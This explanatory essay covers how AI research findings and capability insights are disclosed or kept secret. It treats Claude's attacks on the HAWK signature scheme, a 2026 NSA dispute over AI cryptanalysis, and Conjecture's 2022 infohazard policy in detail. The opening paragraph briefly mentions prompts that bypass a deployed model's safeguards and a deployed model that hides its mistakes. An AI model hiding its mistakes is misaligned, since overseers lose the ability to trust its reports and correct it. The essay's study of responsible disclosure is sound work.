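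The software disclosure procedure suits prompts that bypass a deployed model's safeguards. The company that runs the model can block the prompt or retrain the model, which benefits its users. The fix may be less complete than a software patch, since a reworded prompt may still work. An alignment researcher who finds that a deployed model hides its mistakes should therefore tell its developer. The decision is harder if explaining the behaviour would also show how to train a more capable model. In that case, the researcher can report the behaviour and its risks but leave out the method.

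There is less guidance for flaws that AI models discover. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, pointed out that a US executive order of June 2026 set out how the government would assess models' hacking abilities but gave no procedure for disclosing flaws the models found.

### HAWK

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Cryptographers had designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with researchers at the company, found the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) also described a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

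eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* explained that HAWK was still a candidate in the selection process run by NIST, the US standards body. No users depended on it, so nobody needed protection while its designers looked for a fix. Publication helped the people choosing a standard avoid a weak one. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

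Other people could also easily confirm the HAWK result. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that anyone could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check. Capabilities insights are often even harder to check, because confirming one may take a training run that neither the researcher nor the reviewer can afford.

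Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is replacing its old public-key encryption and is still considering candidates such as HAWK. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would defeat all the hard mathematical problems on which encryption depends.

### The December 2026 dispute over encryption

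The findings that alarmed the US government later that year had wider implications because they concerned encryption already in use. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

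The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). According to VandeHei, it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser responded to the dispute in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research,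 because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

Goldwasser's reason resembles Project Zero's reason for deadlines. If others will soon find a weakness, secrecy protects the public only briefly, and defenders need to use that time. In cryptography, they can use it to move to newer schemes that they have more reason to trust. The NSA issued a public warning in early December and then published specific guidance. Faisal cites a Financial Times report that the labs' unpublished findings had prompted the warning.

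Project Zero has tried a similar approach with software. Since July 2025, it has announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that this lets other companies prepare to install the fix without giving attackers useful technical details. The encryption warning likewise told defenders to act but did not explain how an attack would work. However, replacing encryption everywhere takes far longer than 90 days, and CERT/CC extends its deadline when a fix requires changes to a standard.

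MadHatter's guess about the NSA was right for encryption, where the agency has expertise and a duty to protect government systems. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it may gain from keeping a weakness secret. MadHatter's worry about a recipient who stalls to gain an advantage therefore applies to the NSA too. Officials' power over research is also part of the dispute about who should decide.

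The encryption case gives little guidance on disclosing a new way to train models. People can respond to a warning about vulnerable encryption by changing their encryption, but a warning that somebody has found a new training method would not let them protect themselves and might prompt other developers to look for the method.

### What alignment researchers can borrow

Alignment researchers can adopt several habits from computer security without committing to eventual publication. The most useful is choosing a recipient before the need arises. CERT/CC gives early information to people it trusts who can contribute to a solution. By the same test, a researcher with a capabilities insight would share it with trusted safety researchers who could use it, and working at a lab would not be enough to qualify someone. Project Zero is stricter and normally shares its reports only with whoever must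 write the fix, because wider sharing had led to leaks and slower fixes. An organisation or training programme could publish the name of a person who takes questions about sharing sensitive ideas, as software companies list an address for security reports.

The disclosure deadline can also apply to ideas if it becomes a date for deciding whether to publish. Anthropic aims to take a report to an outside coordinator if a software maintainer has not replied within 15 days. A researcher whose reviewer does not answer could move on to a second reviewer. On the agreed date, the researcher can post the idea, post a version without the sensitive part, or withhold it and set another date. Reconsidering a withheld idea every six months, for example, would let the researcher notice if somebody else had published it and secrecy no longer served a purpose.

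Researchers should state their terms at the start. Project Zero puts its deadline in the first message and applies the same rule to everyone, so no software maker can reasonably claim to be surprised. A researcher could likewise put the terms of a private review in the first message, along with who else already knows the idea.

A written record makes these arrangements easier to enforce. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* publicly lists each flaw's product, report date and deadline, but no technical details. On 3 November 2026 the list included six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Android and Pixel products made by Google, the team's own employer.

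A list of withheld AI ideas would usually have to be private, because even a short description can give away an idea hazard. It could record the subject, the date, everyone who knows the idea, the reason for withholding it and the next review date. It should also include any reviewer's disagreement, as CERT/CC posts a software maker's statement even when the maker disputes the finding. A researcher who wants credit later can post a cryptographic hash of the write-up, a short code that can prove the text existed when the hash was posted without revealing it at the time.

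Researchers who kept such records for several years could check which of their withheld ideas the labs later adopted, which failed and which nobody else tried. This would help fill a gap in the transformer re-tests, which covered only published ideas.

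## Writing a policy for an organisation: Conjecture's 2022 document

An organisation needs written rules because its employees know one another's work and any of them could disclose it, whereas a researcher working alone can settle each doubtful idea as it comes up. The fullest published example is Conjecture's policy of July 2022. Conjecture posted it so that outsiders could hold the company to it and suggest improvements. It also thought that organisations with similar rules could talk to one another more freely. The published rules match the company's internal document word for word, except that they omit the details of its computer security.

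Connor Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, had helped found EleutherAI, an open-source research community where ideas were hard to contain because so much of the discussion was public. While Conjecture was still writing its rules, he argued on the forum that a good policy should give people time to think before they do something they cannot undo, by making publishing deliberate rather than as hard as possible.

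### What the rules cover

The policy applies to employees, interns and outside collaborators, and covers only information that directly advances artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. It excludes facts that would merely embarrass the company, and Conjecture wrote that it should explicitly extend the policy if it wanted to hide other kinds of information. This narrow written scope makes it harder for a leader to call evidence of misconduct an infohazard, which a reader of Yudkowsky's post had worried about.

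Conjecture listed five kinds of leak that staff should presume to be infohazardous:

1. code that trains networks faster
2. a new technique that trains networks faster
3. a new, specific theory that leads to such techniques
4. the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a published technique for training networks faster
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using, building or deploying one

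The two items about published techniques are included because they draw attention to an idea, as in Bostrom's attention hazard. Few published modifications gave a reliable gain when other teams re-tested them, so a developer who learned that a competent team had adopted a particular one would know which to try first.

Taken literally, the fourth item covers too much. It would stop a researcher from naming Adam, a published technique for training networks faster, in the methods section of a paper, even though nearly everyone already used it. An adapted version of the list would be better if it exempted techniques that are already standard. The fifth item affects ordinary professional life, since a job advertisement, a question after a talk and an enthusiastic comment on a preprint can all show interest.

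Every item on the list concerns the speed of training. The policy would also cover a way to make a finished model reason better, but employees would have to work that out without an example.

### Secret, private and public

Every project has one of three disclosure levels. Staff may share a secret project only with named individuals and a private project only with named groups, such as "Conjecture and Redwood" (Redwood Research is another alignment organisation). They may discuss a public project with anyone.

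Conjecture preferred to label whole projects and code repositories as secret, because people find it easier to remember that a project is secret than which of a hundred insights are. The company accepted that this would make some harmless information secret too. Labelling whole projects also weakens the policy's narrow scope, because everything related to a secret project is secret unless its members have cleared it. That would include an awkward fact about how somebody ran the project, as well as the technique.

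Even inside the company, the rule is "need to know". Employees may tell colleagues that they work on something secret, but nothing more, and ideally nobody outside a project knows how many secret projects there are.

The private level is looser. Conjecture admitted that the groups would have fuzzy boundaries because nobody has time to record every conversation, and it advised staff to use the level sparingly. Staff must not put private information in papers or forum posts, and may discuss it on chat platforms only in small, protected spaces where they know who is reading.

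Public information includes anything on LessWrong or in EleutherAI's open chat channels. Staff should still use some discretion, just as they would not email everybody about a remark they made at a conference. The company can stop talking about a public idea, but should assume the idea will stay public.

### How many people can keep a secret

Conjecture justified the short lists of names with a calculation. If each person independently keeps every secret with probability *p*, then all *n* people do so with probability *p*ⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people, and the table adds a group of five.

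| Chance that each person keeps all secrets | Chance that all 30 do | Chance that all 5 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

The percentages for individuals are illustrations, since Conjecture had no measurements of how often people leak.

The assumption of independence ignores causes that make several people leak at once. One badly configured chat channel can expose everybody's messages, and leaks may be concentrated in careless offices. If each person still has a 95 per cent chance of not leaking but leaks cluster in this way, the chance that none of the 30 leaks is higher than 21 per cent, and could in theory be as high as 95 per cent. But people may become less careful as more of their colleagues know the secret, which would lower the figure again.

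Some people are also more reliable than others. Suppose 25 of the 30 are each 99 per cent likely to keep quiet and the other five only 75 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent, and the chance that all 30 keep quiet is 18 per cent. Leaving out the five raises it to 78 per cent. Choosing whom to tell can therefore matter more than shortening the list at random.

In this calculation, the chance that nothing leaks stays the same if the company is split into silos, groups that do not share their secrets with one another. If 30 people form six groups of five and each person still has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, that chance is still 21 per cent. But each project has a 77 per cent chance of staying secret, and one person's slip exposes only one project. Silos would also help if people with fewer secrets slipped less often, which Conjecture believed but did not include in its formula.

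The company also noted that people find it easier to keep a secret for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret for one year, the chance that five people all keep it for three years is 46 per cent.

### The access document

Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about the project and which facts are "whitelisted", meaning that those people may share them more widely. Everyone who knows a secret must agree in writing before the project's members whitelist a fact about it, and the fact then becomes private information. The infohazard coordinator, who has access to every project, must follow the same rule.

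Whitelisting a fact lets people answer ordinary questions. For example, a team that needs most of the company's graphics chips for a month might whitelist the fact that it is running a large experiment on training data. Colleagues can then plan around the shortage without learning the method.

Conjecture acknowledged that the document listing a project's members was itself a small security risk, because anyone who found it would learn whom to approach. The company accepted the risk because without a list nobody could be sure who was allowed to hear what. It kept each list in a folder that only the project's members could open.

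### The infohazard coordinator

Leahy was the coordinator, and the policy names Gabe, Sid and Adam, in that order, to succeed him. Staff can take doubtful cases to the coordinator, who also helps to set standards. Conjecture wanted whoever was running the company to know everything it was working on or had deliberately chosen not to work on. If Conjecture works with another organisation on a secret or private project, the other organisation's coordinator also has access to it.

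People in the line of succession for coordinator get no access in advance, and the access documents are in folders that only project members can open. If a coordinator left suddenly, the next one might not know which secret projects existed.

A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had found it very hard to make strategic decisions with nobody to discuss them with, and warned that Leahy could have the same problem because he would know many things that no single colleague knew. The commenter suggested that two people should know every secret. On Conjecture's assumptions, this would only slightly increase the risk of a leak. If each person is 95 per cent reliable, adding a sixth person to a five-person secret lowers the chance of keeping it from 77 to 74 per cent. It would also give the company a successor who already knew the projects. Whether even two people should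 have so much control is part of the dispute over who should decide.

The same commenter expected the coordinator to slow research down, as people with power over a project tend to do if they are not in constant contact with it. Conjecture's policy has no time limits. The commenter proposed these:

- **Sharing a private project with a particular person:** an answer the same day, and ideally within three hours.
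- **Adding somebody to a secret project:** an answer within two days.
- **Changing a disclosure level:** an opinion within five working days, and then either a refusal or a plan for the change, set in motion within two weeks of the request.

The commenter thought that without such limits, a project might finish two months late because its members had waited to consult people who could have sped it up. The commenter was unsure about secrecy in general and asked the company not to give the suggestions too much weight, but a response time is easy to add to a policy and to check.

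### One project from start to publication

Suppose Mara, a fictional researcher at Conjecture, has a public project to build the tool imagined earlier, which traces a model's habits to its training text. She finds that the tool can also halve training time by showing which passages to leave out. The table shows whose agreement she needs at each step before she can publish that finding.

| Step | Who must agree |
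|---|---|
| Start a secret project | The coordinator, who accepts by default |
| Whitelist one fact about it | Everyone who knows the secret, in writing |
| Add Priya, an engineer | The current members. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. If nobody objects, he can still veto |
| Make the project private and share it with Redwood | All project members and the coordinator |
| Tell a particular researcher at Redwood | Nobody, but Mara must follow a procedure |
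| Publish | All project members, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |

Anyone could ask the coordinator to make a new project secret, and Leahy could refuse only by showing that the matter was too complicated to accept at once. Conjecture wanted any project that could conceivably advance capabilities to start as secret. Mara, the project lead and the coordinator would discuss what the project covers, where written records of it already exist, who knows about it and who should. They would then move her notes and code to a restricted folder. The tool could remain public while the training method became a separate secret project.

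Before adding Priya, Mara would talk to the project lead and then tell the other members, so that they could object. Conjecture expected the coordinator to overrule a unanimous team only if he had private information about the new person. This depends on his good faith, because he could hardly reveal that information to justify the veto.

**Becoming private.** Every member can veto this step, so, as another commenter pointed out, a secret becomes harder to make private as more people learn it. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, a three-person team reaches unanimity 73 per cent of the time and a ten-person team 35 per cent. This is backwards in one respect, because a secret that ten people know is more likely to have leaked already. The commenter wanted the number of votes needed to rise more slowly than the size of the group. The Lightcone commenter opposed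 consensus in any organisation that has to move fast, and preferred to give the decision to one person or, failing that, to let a fixed number of objectors block it.

If Mara wanted to tell somebody at Redwood, she would check whether anyone there already knew, explain the infohazard considerations and which groups had access, and then notify her colleagues that she had shared the information. If in doubt, she would ask first.

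**Publishing.** The outside reviewers are meant to catch cases where a team is too attached to its own result. When Conjecture posted the policy, it was considering Yudkowsky, Wentworth and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, but it was still asking people and had confirmed nobody. The Lightcone commenter warned that outside consultation tends to take months when people expect days, and suggested that reviewers agree in advance to vote within a fixed period, such as a month of each request.

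The publishing rule has some gaps that matter if people disagree. It does not mention the coordinator, although the rule for making a secret private does, so publishing may not require his agreement. "All members" could mean the project's own staff or everyone with access, and these groups differ once researchers at Redwood know the result. For joint projects, Conjecture wanted both organisations to choose somebody they trusted to settle such questions. The policy also doesn't define a strong majority, or require members to add reviewers to the access document before the reviewers read the result.

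Moving a project back towards secrecy is harder. Conjecture told staff to avoid making public information private, and to make public or private information secret only when it was particularly sensitive, because visible suppression attracts attention. Anyone proposing the change would have to make the case to the project lead or the coordinator. The coordinator and, in most cases, the lead would have to agree. Members would then, where feasible, tell everyone with access to a formerly private project that it was now secret and ask them to read the policy. People who had stopped working on the project would go on a separate list, because they would still know the secret.

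### Leaks, dismissal and review

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeated the policy, and promised to dismiss anyone who leaked an infohazard on purpose, including senior leaders. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional, and everyone who knows the secret can see how he decided. If Leahy himself came under suspicion, Gabe would decide, perhaps with help from the trusted outsiders. Gabe would then be judging his own chief executive, and might first have to learn the secret.

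Conjecture wanted employees to report their mistakes quickly and promised to be lenient in the first months. It also said it would not fire people for raising a concern in good faith, but made an exception for "particularly egregious" sharing. That exception gives employees a reason to keep quiet about their most serious mistakes, which the company most needs to hear about. A safer rule would promise not to punish anyone for reporting a leak, whatever the company decides about the leak itself.

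A more recent policy, described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), gives staff more help with admitting mistakes. The evaluator logs slips and near-misses and reviews each one. Staff can report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, and METR openly recognises people who handle confidential information carefully. Its rules mainly protect secrets that AI developers share with it, such as access to unreleased models, and it expects to publish much of its own research. An alignment organisation could still copy the log and use its record of how often people slip to replace the guessed percentages in the leak calculation.

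Conjecture planned to review its policy with the whole team every quarter, looking especially for unclear or contradictory rules. Project leaders would update their access documents during the same review. One commenter asked for a public follow-up after about six months, and pointed out that the company might struggle to report on its secrecy without leaking something.

### Awkward conversations

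Conjecture kept a set of example situations alongside the policy, with possible but non-binding responses. The examples are useful because most people have little practice at keeping a large part of their working life secret.

If a researcher from another organisation asks at a conference what Conjecture's staff are working on, an employee may describe the public projects and say that private and secret ones exist. The employee may also mention a private project if the researcher belongs to a group with access to it.

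Suppose a Conjecture employee with a secret project is at an informal gathering, where someone they may never meet again describes an exciting related idea. Conjecture advised the employee to say nothing about the project, because the slow approval process is meant to prevent disclosure in a rushed conversation. The employee may ask how far the other person has got, but should be careful, since detailed questions can reveal interest that staff are supposed to hide under the fifth presumptive infohazard.

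An employee who sees somebody discussing a similar idea in public might want to warn them. Conjecture recommended this only for people who were confident they could do it without revealing anything. It said everyone else should first consult the project lead and the coordinator. An employee who had already revealed something should also consult them before going back to the listeners, because asking people to keep quiet shows them that what they heard was important.

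Conjecture asked staff not to volunteer that they were keeping secrets, but to be honest about it if somebody asked directly. It called this "meta-honesty". It also recommended changing the subject in most cases and refusing outright only when necessary. The two pieces of advice can conflict, because a listener can infer that a topic is secret from the pattern of answers, for example when an employee talks freely about four topics but becomes vague about a fifth.

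A commenter recommended preparing approved statements in advance, so that people who already knew the secret could check what each one implied and employees could rehearse them. The commenter saw a disadvantage in collecting sensitive material in one place but thought prepared statements were better than having people improvise.

METR does something similar. New staff get individual training in which they practise answering a colleague's sensitive questions. The policy supplies standard answers and warns about remarks that seem harmless. For example, if an employee confirms that METR has no access to a certain model, every later refusal to comment will look like confirmation that it has access. Staff also avoid blanket statements such as "no lab currently has anything close to" some ability, because listeners may assume that the speaker has inside knowledge. METR lists other places where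 information slips out, such as the names of calendar events on meeting-room displays and forecasts on public prediction markets.

### Documents, partners and codenames

Conjecture told its staff to share secret and private information aloud by default and to avoid writing it down where possible. It acknowledged that writing helps people coordinate, but software often saves text automatically, without the writer noticing. Google Docs, for instance, keeps deleted passages in a document's editing history. Employees who had to share a document with another organisation were to give named people view-only access, so that nobody could open the history or pass on a link.

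Relying on speech makes research harder, because colleagues need written results to catch one another's mistakes and people remember technical details badly. METR relies more on technical controls. It has six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, and starts the name of each chat channel and document with its level so that staff do not have to remember it. Staff cannot share a document outside the organisation without marking it for external sharing. METR makes a separate copy of its code for each model it tests before release, and only the people on that evaluation can open the copy.

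METR also gives every such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, in case somebody overhears them. Codenames would suit Conjecture's secret projects too, provided they did not hint at the subject.

Conjecture separately warned employees against telling secrets to their romantic partners. An employee may be right to trust their partner, but Conjecture argued that an exception would force every colleague to judge everybody else's partner. By the leak calculation, if all five members of a project told one person each, ten people would know, and the chance of keeping the secret would fall from 77 to 60 per cent. An employee with a strong reason could ask the team to add the partner to the secret.

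### The strain of keeping secrets

Conjecture expected secrecy to be hard on its employees. Many were young immigrants whose friends were mostly colleagues, and much of their conversation was about their projects. Conjecture wrote that the difficulty reflected reality, that making it easier might make things worse, and that by default it should avoid employing people who had trouble keeping secrets. But it did not have time to select people perfectly, and it thought most people could not predict how they would cope with secrecy.

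It therefore treated strain as a security problem as well as a personal one, since a stressed or lonely person is more likely to reveal secrets. It listed factors that raise the risk, including having only secret projects, working on them for a long time, finding the work frightening and having close friends outside the group. It suggested giving people some non-secret work, building secret teams from colleagues who were already open with one another, and adding someone to each team for emotional support. The support person would know only the outline of the project, though even that would reveal too much if the secret were an idea hazard.

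The company promised none of these remedies. Two employees had volunteered as confidants for people who did not want to go to the leadership. Conjecture also wanted secrecy to carry no social penalty, and did not want access to a secret to become a mark of status. A junior engineer might know something that a senior one did not.

A reader of Conjecture's post on the Effective Altruism Forum thought people were more tempted to leak information that others badly wanted, which suggests that the point about status matters in practice. The reader asked how an organisation could find out whether someone would leak when angry or desperate, and suggested testing people as little as possible. The reader also suggested that employees might pretend to work for a different company, which would be hard to reconcile with meta-honesty.

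### Recognising an infohazard

When Leventov asked the forum in November 2022 for the best current policy, someone pointed him to Conjecture's. He answered that it was more of a process document. He had wanted help deciding whether to treat a particular idea as infohazardous, and why. He found that, apart from a list of five examples, the policy left that decision to the project leads and the coordinator, unless the company had secret criteria.

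The text largely supports him. Under the policy, staff should begin a project as secret if it could "conceivably" advance capabilities, which covers almost any work on how networks function. The example situations are more permissive, allowing an employee to discuss an idea openly if it is useful for alignment and very unlikely to improve capabilities. Neither passage specifies how unlikely that improvement must be, and only the stricter one is part of the policy. The examples also don't settle another commenter's question about what they could say to convince a friend that powerful AI was near, which usually means pointing to techniques that seem promising.

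Conjecture knew that this was missing. It planned to revisit the rule on new projects after some months and write better guidelines for choosing a disclosure level. In the meantime, secrecy by default let teams judge the danger later, with more evidence. But members and outside reviewers still need a standard when they vote on publication, and without one, a cautious member can block it indefinitely.

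Biosecurity researchers have also wanted clearer guidance on what counts as hazardous. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a manual to provide it, even if the manual erred on the side of caution. When people are unsure whether a subject is hazardous, they avoid it, and their silence leads others to avoid it too. An AI organisation could build such a manual from its own decisions. Each time the coordinator ruled on a project, he could add the deciding reason, such as a gain that persisted in a larger model or a method that developers already used. Some entries would have to stay secret, but staff could read the rest.

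### The version on Conjecture's site

Conjecture's website has the full text, dated 29 July 2022, and a shorter version, *Information Hazard Policy*, dated July 2022. Their rules are almost identical, with the same five presumptive infohazards, disclosure levels, consent rules, penalties and quarterly review.

The shorter version leaves out most of the explanation, including the reasons for having a policy, the leak calculation, the example situations, the advice on documents and conversations, and the section on strain. It no longer names possible outside reviewers, although members must still get a strong majority of "external trusted sources" before they publish. It also drops the promise to write better guidelines for choosing a disclosure level, without adding any guidelines in its place.

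The line of succession now runs by job title, from the chief executive through two other senior executives to the research leads. Titles are better because they stay correct when people leave. But the rule on violations still has the old chain of first names and refers to the list of "Trusted Sources" above, which is no longer there. This suggests that somebody cut the shorter version down from the longer one without checking the references.

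The shorter version also still names Leahy as coordinator, although he led the company only until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. An outside collaborator who relied on the page would not know whom to ask about a secret project. METR ends its own description by stating that it was accurate as of 17 February 2026 and that the measures may change.

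## How the policies worked in practice

Conjecture put its rules into use in 2022, but little evidence of how they worked is public. The company described the results in one paragraph of a review that November. The following June, two anonymous members of the AI safety community criticised the policy, and Conjecture replied without discussing it. Other groups have revealed even less about their practices. The best-documented arrangements date from 2026, when outside evaluators working with frontier labs began to disclose how much the labs had removed from their reports.

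### Conjecture's report after four months

Four months after publishing its policy, Conjecture reported in *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that the policy was binding on all employees. This was the nearest thing to the public follow-up that a reader had requested after about six months. Many people and organisations had expressed support, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted such a policy privately. It did not name that organisation, so outsiders cannot check the claim or compare the two policies. A few weeks earlier, porby's proposed repository had met a similar response. People thought it might be useful, but nobody wanted to run it.

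Conjecture did not report how many projects were secret, how long the coordinator took to answer requests, or whether anyone had leaked anything. Its rules explain the first omission, since people who do not need to know should ideally not learn how many secret projects exist. They don't explain the other two, because a company could publish its average waiting time or the number of slips staff had reported without hinting at any secret idea.

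Conjecture wrote that its software for running and studying language models was comparable to that of many large industry labs, and better in some areas, but it named no techniques. Its infohazard policy may be the reason, since its list of presumptive infohazards includes the company's use of published methods for training networks faster.

Conjecture wrote that most of its efforts in its first months had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and that its attempts at coordination had not slowed capabilities relative to safety. In the paragraph on the policy, it added that developers were still releasing ever more capable models. The continued releases suggest that Conjecture had achieved little by then in persuading organisations to adopt similar rules, but they are not a fair test of the policy's other aim, which was to stop leaks from one small company.

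Conjecture also decided to publish more. It had spent months polishing a few pieces of work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment, and now planned to post rough results quickly unless they were infohazardous. The company therefore blamed its slow output on polishing rather than secrecy, which is slight evidence against the Lightcone commenter's prediction that the coordinator would delay projects. But the policy was only four months old, and Conjecture did not report how long approvals took.

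Under Conjecture's policy, any project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as secret and pass outside review before publication. Yet its researchers worked in sprints of about two weeks and posted preliminary reports, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the policy. The company probably classified most of this work as public from the start, which would mean that it applied the rule on new projects less strictly than the wording suggests.

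One of those reports covered sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that separate a model's internal activity into individual features. A commenter later wrote that Conjecture's early posts on this and a related technique had led several independent researchers to change research direction.

Readers of the forum version, *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), welcomed the change. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, had found the infohazard policy thoughtful, though he disagreed with some of the company's writing. He recalled that his main advice to Conjecture had been to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them. Neel Nanda thought interpretability had many small results that one person could produce in a day and that someone should write up. He added that researchers outside academia can share unfinished work more easily because their careers suffer less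 if someone else publishes first.

### The June 2023 critique

The anonymous critique on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly concerned Conjecture's research and leadership. The critics described the company's infohazard policy as a fairly standard way of dividing research into silos, similar to the practice of hedge funds and classified projects. They thought the policy might be good for Conjecture to have, but did not consider it a research achievement, although the company had listed it among its accomplishments.

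Their more serious objection concerned Conjecture's plan, announced in February 2023, to build "cognitive emulations", AI systems that reason in a humanlike way and have limited abilities. The critics wrote that the plan was hard to evaluate because Conjecture was withholding details under its infohazard policy. Several readers had asked for a concrete research path, the strategic assumptions behind the plan, and enough detail to judge whether it could work, but according to the critics, Conjecture had not answered them. The critics suggested that the company publish more or, if it had specific infohazards in mind, show the details to a few trusted safety researchers.

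The announcement of the plan links to the policy, so the critics' explanation is plausible. But there is no public record of which details the company withheld. Some of what readers wanted, such as the company's assumptions about strategy, also seems to fall outside the policy, which covers only information that directly advances AGI. Conjecture may have applied the policy more broadly than it was written, or it may have had no finished answer to give. Outsiders could not tell which, and this made it harder for funders and job applicants to judge the company's main project.

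The critics also argued that the policy had no legal force. As they understood it, either Leahy, the chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn it. The founders controlled most of the voting shares, and venture capital firms owned about a third of the company. The critics therefore hesitated to rely on the policy if it conflicted with commercial pressure.

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeated its infohazard policy, so they may well have had a legal duty to follow it. An engineer could lose their job for breaking the policy, but the company's leadership was free to abolish it.

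The critics also warned that Conjecture's policy concentrated power in the chief executive, the only person who could see every project. They said staff would find it harder to evaluate the company's strategy and might not know whether its work was adding to the risk from AI. The critics were unsure how serious this was, because they did not know how much Conjecture was keeping from its employees.

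Conjecture's executives called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. They objected to inaccuracies, outdated criticisms and references to private conversations that they could not rebut. They said they had discussed strategy in August 2022 with about 15 people who recommended grants for the FTX Future Fund, a large charitable fund, and with the fund's own team. They considered this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had undergone, and offered to publish the conversations if the other participants agreed.

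If that account is right, Conjecture was willing to explain itself in confidence soon after it published the policy. But the audience was deciding on grants, and nothing in the reply indicates that the audience reviewed secret technical work. The executives did not respond to the points about legal force, the coordinator or the missing details of cognitive emulation.

One commenter defending Conjecture thought much of the critique was fair but too confident for people with no inside knowledge. The commenter pointed out that much of Conjecture's research was not public and that the critics could have asked its employees about their experience. The complaint is reasonable, but outsiders' praise of the secret work is equally unreliable for the same reason. Another reader, with no connection to the company, found the policy remarkable and controversial, but would side with Conjecture's reply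 if forced to choose. In a separate forum post, someone asked the anonymous critics to reveal their funding and affiliations so that readers could judge their motives.

### Outside reviewers, former staff and the policy in 2026

Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth as outside reviewers, and all four had commented on a draft of the policy. Kosoy, whose forum post had called for such a document two years before, had also commented. Their comments on the draft do not show that any of them agreed to judge Conjecture's projects.

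In August 2026, the full policy on Conjecture's website still said, in a 2022 note, that the company was contacting possible reviewers and would name them once they confirmed. Neither the company nor any of the four seems to have described a vote. Reviewers may have agreed to serve only if they were not named, Conjecture may never have wanted to publish a project that began as secret or private, or the company may never have set the system up. This matters for discipline as well as publication, because Conjecture intended to use the same list if Leahy himself was suspected of leaking.

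Little is known about how Conjecture's employees experienced the rules. The researchers who published under the name janus left in late 2022, and several interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, left after the company turned to cognitive emulation. The critics did not attribute these departures to secrecy. Someone who disagreed with the critics had spoken to current and former staff, who thought that Conjecture prepared people better for a career in alignment than a Google team working on something else would. This second-hand report doesn't cover the strain of keeping secrets, which Conjecture had expected to be considerable.

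It is also unclear whether the policy still applied in 2026. Conjecture had promised to review it every quarter, so about 16 reviews should have taken place by August 2026. Both versions on its site are dated July 2022, and neither reflects a review. The company may have updated its internal document without replacing the public copies. But Conjecture published the policy partly so that outsiders could hold the company to it, and they cannot do that without knowing which rules are current.

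### EleutherAI's informal restraint

The critics also doubted that the policy would last, because Leahy had changed his position on openness before. As a student in 2019, he planned to release his own partial copy of GPT-2, was persuaded to wait, and published it a week after OpenAI released the original. In 2021 he argued that releasing large language models would help alignment. A year later he introduced what the critics considered one of the most restrictive policies at any AI company. They advised readers to treat it as "a short-term stance not a long-term commitment".

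One commenter replied that changing one's mind in response to evidence is a virtue, and that criticising people for it discourages them from admitting it. The critics answered that Leahy had moved from one extreme to the other without much new evidence or public explanation.

Leahy denied that EleutherAI had ever had a policy of releasing everything, and wrote that it had weighed the advantages and disadvantages of each publication. He said its members had made several discoveries that they delayed releasing or never released because they considered them infohazards, and that it would not have released a model that went beyond the best existing ones. He thought the community had done very well at this, given that anybody could join its discussions. He did not describe the withheld discoveries, so this part of the account rests on his word.

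The models EleutherAI released are easier to check. In February 2022 it published GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, which it believed was the largest of its kind that anyone could download. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters, so the release did not advance the frontier. It may still have helped developers who were further behind, whom Shevlane and Dafoe expected to benefit most from publication. The critics pointed out that EleutherAI had originally hoped to publish a model comparable to GPT-3, but they acknowledged that its models had helped safety researchers, who used the earlier GPT-J to study how language models store facts.

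Leahy's reasons for stricter rules at Conjecture were mostly practical. EleutherAI was a loose group of volunteers, so it could not protect ideas as a company can, and it had no control over people who left. CarperAI grew out of EleutherAI but operated independently, and the critics understood that Stability AI, known for its image generator, had recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's community.

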